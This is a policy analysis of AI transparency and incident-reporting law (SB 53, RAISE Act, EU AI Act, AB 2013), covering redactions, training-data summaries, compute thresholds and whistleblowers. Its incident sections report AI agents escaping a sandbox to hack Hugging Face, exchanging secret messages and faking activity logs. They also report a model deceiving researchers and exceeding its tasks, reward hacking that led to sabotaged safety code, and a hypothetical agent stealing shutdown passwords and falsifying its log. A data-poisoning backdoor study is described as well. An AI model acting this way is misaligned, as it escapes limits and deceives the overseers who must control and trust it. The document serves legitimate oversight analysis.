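The reason for secrecy should also still apply when a company invokes it. Publishing a gap in a filter is dangerous while the gap is open, but much less so after the company has closed it. For example, Anthropic's August report states that before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the company's vendors and used Anthropic's models without the filters. Publishing this in January would have been reckless. By August, Anthropic had fixed the problem and hoped that other developers would check for the same gap. Commercial reasons for secrecy can last longer, because a training method can stay valuable to competitors long after any related security problem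 is gone.

Hattingh proposes a legal rule under which a company could not use trade secrecy to redact information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The company could still withhold the information if publishing it would endanger public safety, but it would first look for another way to disclose it, such as describing the purpose of a test instead of its method.

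Such a rule would encourage companies to label commercial redactions as security redactions. An elicitation technique that rivals would like to copy might also help a few attackers, so a company could truthfully cite the attackers without mentioning the rivals. Requiring a separate reason for each redacted passage would help, because a company would find it hard to explain how an attacker could use a bare score or the name of a testing firm. Someone who has read the unredacted passage would still have to check the explanation.

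### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and observers expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it had shelved the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

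These news reports leave out nearly everything a system card would contain, including how often the model deceived researchers, what the tests involved and how close it came to passing them. They also don't show how OpenAI's released models do on the same tests. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and a business giving it access to company email would have good reason to ask whether it had a milder form of the same problem.

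California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new frontier model, which means making it available to others. If OpenAI keeps GPT-6.1 Astra to itself, it owes no transparency report and has no need to redact anything or claim a trade secret. Similarly, the EU Code requires a Model Report when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's own promise to publish results applies to major deployments.

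The state might still learn something in confidence. If OpenAI's staff use GPT-6.1 Astra, the company might have to report the model's tendency to deceive people and exceed its instructions in its regular summaries of internal risks for the Office of Emergency Services. The *Frontier Governance Framework* could also require OpenAI to assess those risks, since it covers some internal models that might get around oversight. But if OpenAI stopped using the model altogether, or decided that its behaviour could not lead to a catastrophe, the company might leave that behaviour out of the summaries.

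The deception would probably not count as a critical safety incident either. SB 53 includes deception in that category only if a model uses it to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion is sensible, because otherwise developers would have to report every test that succeeded in provoking deception. But it also means that a company that finds serious deception in such a test and decides not to release the model does not have to file an incident report with the state.

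A duty to publish a full report on every shelved model would burden companies for making a cautious decision, and might discourage them from looking for problems late in development. What went wrong in training could also be a genuine trade secret, as with other failed experiments. A short notice would avoid most of these problems. OpenAI could state which kinds of test GPT-6.1 Astra failed, how often the model misbehaved and whether any released model had failed the same tests, without explaining how Astra was trained.

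Anthropic's treatment of Model 2 shows that a company can publish results for a model it doesn't plan to release. Its policy requires it to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. But the rule applies only to models that staff are already using, so Anthropic could withhold the results if it shelved a model after the first alarming test, as OpenAI may have done.

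## Training details: data, compute and methods

A test score, even one published in full, shows how a model behaved under one set of conditions. To interpret it, a researcher often needs to know how the developer trained the model, including what text it learned from and what behaviour the training rewarded. Companies guard these facts more closely than their test results. The amount of computing power used in training also determines whether the US state laws apply to a model.

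### Why training facts matter for safety

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or close copies of them. The model can then recall the answers instead of working them out. On a test of dangerous knowledge, such as the developer's virus test, contamination would inflate the score and cause a false alarm. It does more harm on a test of good behaviour, because a model trained on the scenarios might pass and still misbehave in a new situation. A developer can search its training data for the test questions, but outsiders usually don't have access to that data.

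Poisoned data is hard to find because an attacker needs so little of it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in training data to make models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. An outside researcher looking for this kind of attack would need to know which sources a developer collected, when it did so and how it screened them.

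Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, and the AI Security Institute removed text about biological threats before training a set of models in 2025. The models resisted relearning the missing knowledge when trained on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat text, although they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering is especially valuable for models with public weights, because anyone can remove their other safeguards. If a developer discloses only that a model refuses dangerous questions, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it and refuses to provide it.

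Training rewards can cause a different problem by teaching a model to cheat. After learning from text, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and a grader, often a computer program, scores its attempts. If a coding model can raise its score by tampering with the program that checks its work, training rewards the tampering. In experiments that Anthropic published in November 2025, a model that had learned such tricks also misbehaved in unrelated situations, and sometimes sabotaged code meant for safety research. An outsider who could examine the tasks and graders might find the loopholes before a model learned to exploit them.

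Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing what it learned from text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures for "pretraining loss" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and noted that labs rarely share such data. This loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning starts. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. A summary of the training text would therefore have missed much of what made the later versions more capable.

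### What the transparency index found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers from Stanford, Princeton, UC Berkeley and elsewhere, is the broadest measure of what developers publish about training. It came out in December 2025 and is the third and most recent edition of the index. Of its 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, including 20 on data and nine on computing. The other 66 cover the model itself and how people use it.

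The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies wrote their own reports, down from 14 in 2024. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or publish more information, which raised the average by almost ten points.

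The index requires disclosure of only the five largest sources of each type of data, because companies disclosed nothing under the broader requirements of earlier editions. A company also generally gets the point if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure, even though the information stays secret.

On average, companies satisfied only 31 percent of the indicators on how they acquired data, 26 percent on computing and 15 percent on the data's basic properties, such as its size and languages. Anthropic and OpenAI got no points for computing, while Google and xAI got one each. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not rule out contamination for any of the 13 flagship models.

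IBM scored 95 overall and satisfied every indicator on data and computing. The index concludes that a company's own priorities largely determine how open it is. That is fair for companies in similar positions, but IBM's example is weaker evidence about frontier developers. Its model had eight billion parameters and cost about $10 million to build, so a rival had less to gain from the details. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most.

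The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of this drop may reflect a harder test, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies also stopped disclosing information of a kind they had previously shared. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, along with the energy consumed and the resulting emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures for its newer model, though it remained one of the highest scorers. Meta's total score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Only about half the companies described the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier editions.

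Trade secrecy explains some of the gaps. Google cited trade secrets and reverse engineering as its reasons for withholding its computing use. But the researchers suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their data, and Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. None of the state laws allows a company to redact information because it fears being sued. A company that wants to hide a source for this reason has to find another justification or avoid mentioning the source.

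These scores describe models from the first half of 2025. Since then, the EU and California have started requiring public summaries of training data.

### Two public summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content, which follows a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed and should take account of trade secrets, so the template calls for more detail about some sources than others.

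It asks for the most detail about data from the web. Developers must name their crawlers (programs that collect web pages), say when the crawlers ran, and list the top 10 percent of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers must also name large public datasets. They need only say whether they have commercial licences for data, not who sold them the data. They can describe other private datasets in general terms unless the datasets are already publicly known.

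Developers also report the amount of data in the template, but only within very wide bands. The highest band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could tick the same box even if one had used five times as much data. Models that were on the market before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

California's AB 2013 has no trade-secret exemption. Since January 2026, it has applied to generative AI systems released since 2022, including many far too small for SB 53 to cover. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* lists exemptions only for certain systems used for security, aircraft operation and national defence. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" covering 12 items, including the datasets' sources or owners, number of data points, collection dates, any cleaning and its purpose, and the use of synthetic (computer-generated) data.

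AB 2013 doesn't define "high-level", which gives developers much of the protection that an exemption would. A company that considers its list of sources a trade secret can write "publicly available websites" and argue that this is a high-level description. Unlike a company redacting a document under SB 53, it doesn't have to mark what it left out or explain why. AB 2013 also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to use its general law on unfair business practices to challenge a summary that was too vague.

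Both summaries mainly serve people who want to know whether a company used their work or personal data. Details that matter for safety are often too small to appear in them. A benchmark's questions may fit in one file, and a summary of trillions of tokens would not show 250 poisoned documents. The EU's list of domains could still give a researcher a lead, for example by showing that a developer had collected a large archive of virology papers. AB 2013 defines training to include testing and validation, so its summaries should arguably cover test data too, but a general description of the training and test data would not reveal whether they overlap.

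| Training fact | EU public summary | AB 2013 summary | AI Office, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test questions in the training data** | Possible leads from large sources | Very little | How the developer obtained and selected data |
| **Poisoned documents** | Main domains and collection dates | General sources and collection dates | Sources and screening methods |
| **Removal of hazardous material** | General measures against illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why | Filtering methods |
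| **Rewards that encourage cheating** | Nothing required | Nothing required | Training methods and main design choices |
| **Computing power** | Nothing required | Nothing required | Amount used |

The AI Office can request these details under Annex XI, but the annex does not specifically require a developer to search its training data for test questions. If the developer has not searched, the AI Office would have to ask it to search or carry out its own investigation.

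### The summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers several systems. It lists publicly available data, data from third-party partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the datasets' size as "trillions of tokens". The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes the document as short but says it touches on all 12 items.

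This disclosure shows that OpenAI trains on users' information and on machine-generated text. Both facts matter for safety because an attacker might try to influence a model through its conversations with users, and a model that generates training data can pass its flaws on to the model trained on it. But the disclosure omits which model generated the data, how much of the total it made up, and how OpenAI screened either source. "Trillions" could mean two trillion or nine hundred trillion, which is too vague for estimating how much computing power a model needed.

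Goodwin reports that Anthropic's document is more structured. That should make the answer to a particular item easier to find, but not necessarily more informative. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that both companies gave broad descriptions, well short of details about particular datasets. A researcher investigating possible contamination or poisoning would know which general types of source to worry about, but would have no dataset to examine.

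In its lawsuit against AB 2013, xAI claims as trade secrets the information a researcher would need to check its training data for poisoned or hazardous material, including its datasets' sources and its cleaning methods. *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, an encyclopedia article, cites commentators at the Institute for Law & AI who think that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance weakens xAI's argument, because it suggests that a company can satisfy the law without revealing anything sensitive. If they are right, safety researchers will learn little from the disclosures that the law requires.

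None of the 12 items in AB 2013 mentions reinforcement learning tasks or how a grader scores them. A developer might describe the tasks as a dataset, but the law doesn't clearly require it. A fully compliant summary may therefore omit reinforcement learning, the training stage that can teach a model to cheat.

### When the threshold is itself a secret

The compute counted towards SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model can therefore become a frontier model through an update. Suppose a company releases a model in spring after using 7.2 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning before releasing a new version in autumn. The total is 1.02 × 10^26, so the company must publish a transparency report for the autumn version but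 not for the spring one.

The company itself calculates whether a model's training compute exceeds SB 53's threshold. The law doesn't require it to publish the total or report it to the state, and the major labs usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. If a large developer publishes no transparency report for a new model, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company broke the law or the model was below the threshold.

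In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. SB 53 may therefore not have required transparency reports for most of Anthropic's releases that year. Anthropic publishes system cards for its main models anyway, but those for models below the threshold are voluntary, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of frontier models might not apply to them.

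Anthropic is probably still subject to SB 53. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold, and Kaplan's statement covered only "most" of the year's models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models may have exceeded 10^26. But a company that never crossed the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, regardless of its revenue or its models' capabilities.

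Anthropic's figures appear to follow the main part of the statutory rule. backslashN reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that they include reinforcement learning and other later training. SB 53 doesn't mention computing power spent on generating synthetic data, on training a larger model that teaches a smaller one, or on failed experiments, so it is less clear how to count these. The European Commission's guidelines count the generation of synthetic data, so a developer could honestly report a higher total for the same model under the guidelines than under SB 53.

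McCandlish also argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has urged regulators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, the level at which the EU already presumes that a model has systemic risk. McCandlish expects this to cover more models from Anthropic than from most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Readers have reason to be careful with a low compute count, since it makes Anthropic look good and relieves it of some duties. But Anthropic's support for a lower threshold makes it less likely that it is understating its figures to escape regulation.

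McCandlish said that relying on the computing-power threshold had kept the OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face outside regulation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California considered the hack to be below SB 53's reporting threshold, but that could refer to the law's narrow definition of an incident rather than the model's computing power.

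### Who could check a developer's count?

Engineers can estimate the number of operations used to train a typical language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For a model that uses 400 billion parameters to process each token and learns from 30 trillion tokens, this gives 7.2 × 10^25 operations. They can check this estimate against the hardware used. About 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, would take 104 days to perform that many operations. If the chip records showed that training had lasted 200 days, the developer would need to explain the difference.

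The formula also supports part of Google's concern about reverse engineering. A competitor who knew a model's total operations and number of parameters could estimate how much data it had learned from. The total alone reveals much less, but still shows how efficiently the company trains. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures put the company at a competitive disadvantage, but said the issue had become too important to keep them secret.

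Outsiders can only guess at most of these inputs. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's disclosure, he halved his estimate of the hardware used and reduced the likely number of active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. If Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations, his original estimate was at least three times the true figure. An error of that size would make it very hard for a journalist or a whistleblower's lawyer to show from public information that a company had crossed the threshold.

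California's Attorney General could probably subpoena the training records, or ask a cloud company how many chips the developer had rented, but would have little reason to suspect a problem when the total is unpublished. New York's DIGIT might be able to require computing figures under its power to add reporting duties. From 2028, the Illinois auditor could check the totals to see whether a developer had wrongly left a model out of its transparency reports. This would not catch a company that wrongly believed none of its models crossed the threshold, because that company would not hire an auditor.

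The AI Office is in the best position to check, because developers must notify the Commission when a model reaches the EU's threshold, and the AI Office can request the computing figures in their technical documentation. Since the EU's threshold is ten times lower, the AI Office should know about many models that fall outside the state laws. But it can't pass the figures to California without a confidentiality agreement.

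Better records would make any of these checks easier. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log every computing job, including its purpose and the chip-hours it used. The logs are meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but they could also show how much computing power went into a particular model. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, and estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to classify most models, but not the autumn model in the example above, which is only 2 percent over the threshold.

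In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has started to report how it divides its computing power among different activities, and it promises to give outside evaluators access to internal data. The breakdown doesn't show how much computing power went into each model, but evaluators with that access could presumably find out.

A developer could also settle whether the law applies without publishing the full figure. For each new model, it could state whether the count was below 10^25, between 10^25 and 10^26, or above 10^26. Competitors would learn little from bands this wide, and the state would have a specific statement to investigate if an employee or a cloud provider contradicted it.

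California may soon reconsider the threshold. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, the state still has to decide which companies the law should cover. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and annually after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department will need to know how much computing power capable models now use, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand those figures from developers.

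## Incident reports and staff disclosures

Incident reports can be the best evidence of whether a company's safeguards work because, unlike evaluation results and training details, they describe what happened when something went wrong. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and all three keep the reports from the public. But the narrow definition of an incident excludes more from disclosure than confidentiality does. The best-known AI incidents of 2026 appear to have fallen outside that definition, and the public learned of them mainly because the companies involved chose to disclose them.

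### An incident from discovery to publication

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from the theft or misuse of a frontier model's weights, death or injury from a loss of control, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". For the third, a single event involving the model must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is deception, which requires no harm but must undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. GPT-6.1 Astra probably fell outside this category. New York and Illinois use essentially the same four categories.

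Suppose a company's internal coding agent copies the passwords to the system that can shut it down, then falsifies its activity log to hide the copying. The situation was not a test, and an engineer discovers what the agent did on 1 March. This would probably be an incident of the fourth kind.

In California, the company would have until 16 March, 15 days after discovery, to report to the Office of Emergency Services. In New York and Illinois, it would have 72 hours from when it knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. New York's governor had proposed a 15-day deadline like California's and a duty that began only once an incident had definitely occurred, but legislators negotiated the stricter rule, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must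 alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The report can be very short. The states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. They don't ask for the cause, the logs or the remedy, and a developer that learns more later may update its report but doesn't have to. The company in the example could write two sentences about a falsified log and leave out how the agent got the passwords. New York could ask for more, because DIGIT's rulemaking power extends to "post-critical safety incident information", as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out.

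Each state exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so the public can't obtain them from the state. In New York, the exemption still applies when DIGIT passes a report to another government body. California's legislature justified the secrecy by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason in the first days, when other attackers might exploit the same weakness, but the exemption has no end date. It applies only to the state's copy, so the developer can still publish its own account.

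Officials may share the report within government. California's Office of Emergency Services or Attorney General can send it to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets or security. According to IRMI's summary of the law, New York leaves DIGIT more discretion and requires it to consider informing the Attorney General. Illinois developers must report directly to the Attorney General. None of the laws requires officials to warn other developers, even though several may run similar agents with the same weakness.

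The public gets an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents officials have reviewed. California must produce one from January 2027, New York from January 2028 and Illinois from January 2029. The reports must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Johnson (2025) notes that readers of California's report won't learn which models were involved. They might read that one developer reported one case of deception during internal use, which would confirm that such incidents happen but wouldn't help anyone prevent another.

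A future federal law could reduce what the states receive. All three laws let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. New York would still require the developer to send it a copy of each federal report when it files that report, but California's law has no such condition.

### Confidential summaries of internal risk

Large frontier developers send the state summaries of internal risk whether or not an incident has occurred, so the summaries could reveal a problem before it does any harm.

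However, a developer can keep a summary vague, as in the earlier example of "occasional logging failures", and California's officials have no express right to see the assessment behind it. It is also unclear whether "internal use" includes training a model, when some of the most worrying behaviour has occurred.

California restricts access to these summaries more tightly than to incident reports. It limits which staff may read them, and the clause that lets officials share incident reports with other agencies doesn't mention the summaries. The state's annual report covers only incidents, so the summaries won't reach the public even in anonymised form. New York and Illinois let their agencies include anything relevant to the safety of frontier models in their annual reports. Those agencies could disclose, for example, that three developers had found AI agents evading their monitors.

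| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for incidents** | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| **First recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency agency and Attorney General |
| **Public access to the report** | None | None | None |
| **First annual report** | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| **Timing of internal-use summaries** | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule DIGIT agrees to | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
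| **Express power to share those summaries** | None | With other government bodies | None |

### Serious incidents under EU law

The EU asks for more detail about a wider range of harm. Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The definition of a serious incident, set out in DLA Piper (2025), includes a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

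The definition includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. Latham & Watkins describe an example from the Commission's draft guidance in which an AI system analyses a patient's results incorrectly and a doctor who relies on the analysis harms the patient. The guidance covers high-risk systems, but it may also show how the Commission reads the definition. No state law would treat this example as a critical safety incident, because the developer didn't lose control of the model and the harm is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

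Developers that signed the EU Code of Practice also have fixed deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates until they have resolved the incident, and a final report after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model involved, the root cause and the developer's response. The American forms omit most of these details.

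European secrecy is at least as strict as California's, since Article 78 protects the reports and neither the Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to publish an annual anonymised summary. The AI Office could therefore learn the cause of an incident without telling the public that it happened, whereas Californians would at least see it counted in a table.

The definition has already caused disputes. OpenAI filed a serious-incident report that the Act may not have required, according to Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026). But it filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), though the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the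 duty applies.

### The Hugging Face hack

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how much the American definition can leave out. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its own role five days later, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

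Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the state considered the hack below the reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the three categories that require harm clearly didn't apply.

Whether the incident falls into the fourth category is less clear than Snow's answer suggests. In late August, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. An agent that fakes its logs during such a test is therefore arguably deceiving its developer in a way the exclusion doesn't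 cover, although KQED reads the law as excluding this kind of evaluation. The developer is the first to judge whether the deception also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The company's own account and the outside investigation therefore had to take the place of an incident report. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity and had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. California's Attorney General has since announced an investigation, which may be able to go further.

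A narrow definition could keep a small office from being overwhelmed by reports of minor failures, but that doesn't justify leaving out the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law leaves room for experimentation by basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms, but the risk in the Hugging Face attack was no longer hypothetical.

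OpenAI has asked California to change SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In the Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and others also conclude that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

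### Would OpenAI have had to report the September escape?

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in a training run was supposed to practise searching a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the company's network filtering and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

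Press coverage made it easy to confuse this incident with others. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own incident report linked the pause to the escape on 20 September. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites.

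SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report that escape. The law applies only to frontier models, though OpenAI's most capable research models may well qualify. There is no sign that anyone stole the weights. The escape could be called a loss of control, but it caused no death or injury, and the visit to a chatbot didn't lead to a catastrophe.

The remaining question is whether the model used deception. The exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception shouldn't apply, because the model was practising a search task. But finding a gap in a filter is not necessarily deceptive. OpenAI would have had a harder time arguing that no deception took place if the model had disguised its traffic to fool the monitors. The company would also have to consider whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It could argue that the model only reached an ordinary website, though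 a critic could reply that a company doesn't halt its most important training runs over something immaterial. On the public facts, the lack of clear deception seems the stronger reason why OpenAI didn't owe a report.

The answer would probably be the same under the New York and Illinois laws. Their "reasonable belief" rule makes companies report sooner and with less certainty, but it doesn't widen the kinds of event they have to report. The escape also doesn't seem to have caused any of the harms listed in the EU AI Act, and the Act is harder to apply because the escape involved a research model rather than one on the market. The Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the attack was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be.

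California may have learned of the September escape confidentially, if OpenAI treated the training run as internal use and assessed the risk. The public learned of it only because OpenAI published a report, which no state law would have required.

| Event | Must the developer report it to California? | Main obstacle to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, no injury | Probably not | Definition |
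| Hugging Face hack | No, according to the state | Definition |
| September escape | Probably not | Definition |
| Agent falsifies its log to hide stolen passwords | Probably | Secrecy |
| Assessment of an internal agent's risks | Only a summary | Summary, then secrecy |

Repealing California's public-records exemption would therefore give the public access to reports of events like the falsified log, but not of the first three events, because the state would never have received reports about them.

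### Staff who report what the company keeps secret

An employee can tell the authorities about a danger even when the company doesn't have to. This matters especially in California. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that enforcement there will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the team that monitors internal agents would normally qualify, but a salesperson who overheard the team discussing a falsified log would not. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility. According to a California Assembly analysis, they removed contractors. This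 is a significant loss because AI companies rely on contractors to test and rate their models.

A covered employee may report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company can't punish the employee or use a contract to prevent the report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground applies even if the company hasn't broken any law. An engineer who thought the September escape revealed such a danger could therefore have reported it even though OpenAI probably didn't have to.

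California's list of recipients leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's own incident reports, whereas the Illinois law includes the equivalent agency. Neither law protects a disclosure to a journalist, an outside researcher or another AI company. Other employees in California have a general right to report violations of law to the government, but they don't have the special protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

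Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns internally and anonymously. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and inform its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the employee has accused. If a California employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

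These staff reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and from January 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised information about them in an annual report to the Legislature and the Governor. Illinois meant to exempt them too, but in what looks like a drafting error, its exemption covers employee reports made under Section 30 of the Act, while the protections are in Section 20. A requester might therefore argue that the reports are open, although other exemptions in Illinois law could still protect them.

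New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, probably because the state's general labour law already provides much of the same protection, and in some ways better protection. Section 740 of the labour law protects current and former employees and many independent contractors, whatever their job, who disclose a suspected violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A contractor who rates a model's answers could be protected in New York but not under SB 53. However, people in New York are generally expected to make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body, unless, for example, they reasonably fear that evidence will disappear or that someone will suffer physical harm.

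Protection from dismissal doesn't by itself prevent a company from suing an employee for revealing a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal, and it extends to contractors. An employer that doesn't mention the immunity in its confidentiality agreements can't later claim extra damages or legal fees from a worker who wasn't told of it.

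An employee who suspects that a redaction in a company's published framework is unlawful can therefore show the Attorney General the unredacted passage. The immunity doesn't cover sending the passage to a newspaper or accessing files without authorization.

An employee may believe that a model is dangerous but that the company has complied with every rule. SB 53 may protect their job if they tell the Attorney General, but the federal immunity may not cover the trade secrets they reveal, because it requires them to suspect a violation. They could describe the danger without the technical details, or ask a lawyer whether the company's public statements were misleading, which would be a violation, but a frightened employee might reasonably decide to say nothing.

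### What aviation does differently

American aviation has a way to learn from mistakes without first deciding whom to punish. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA.

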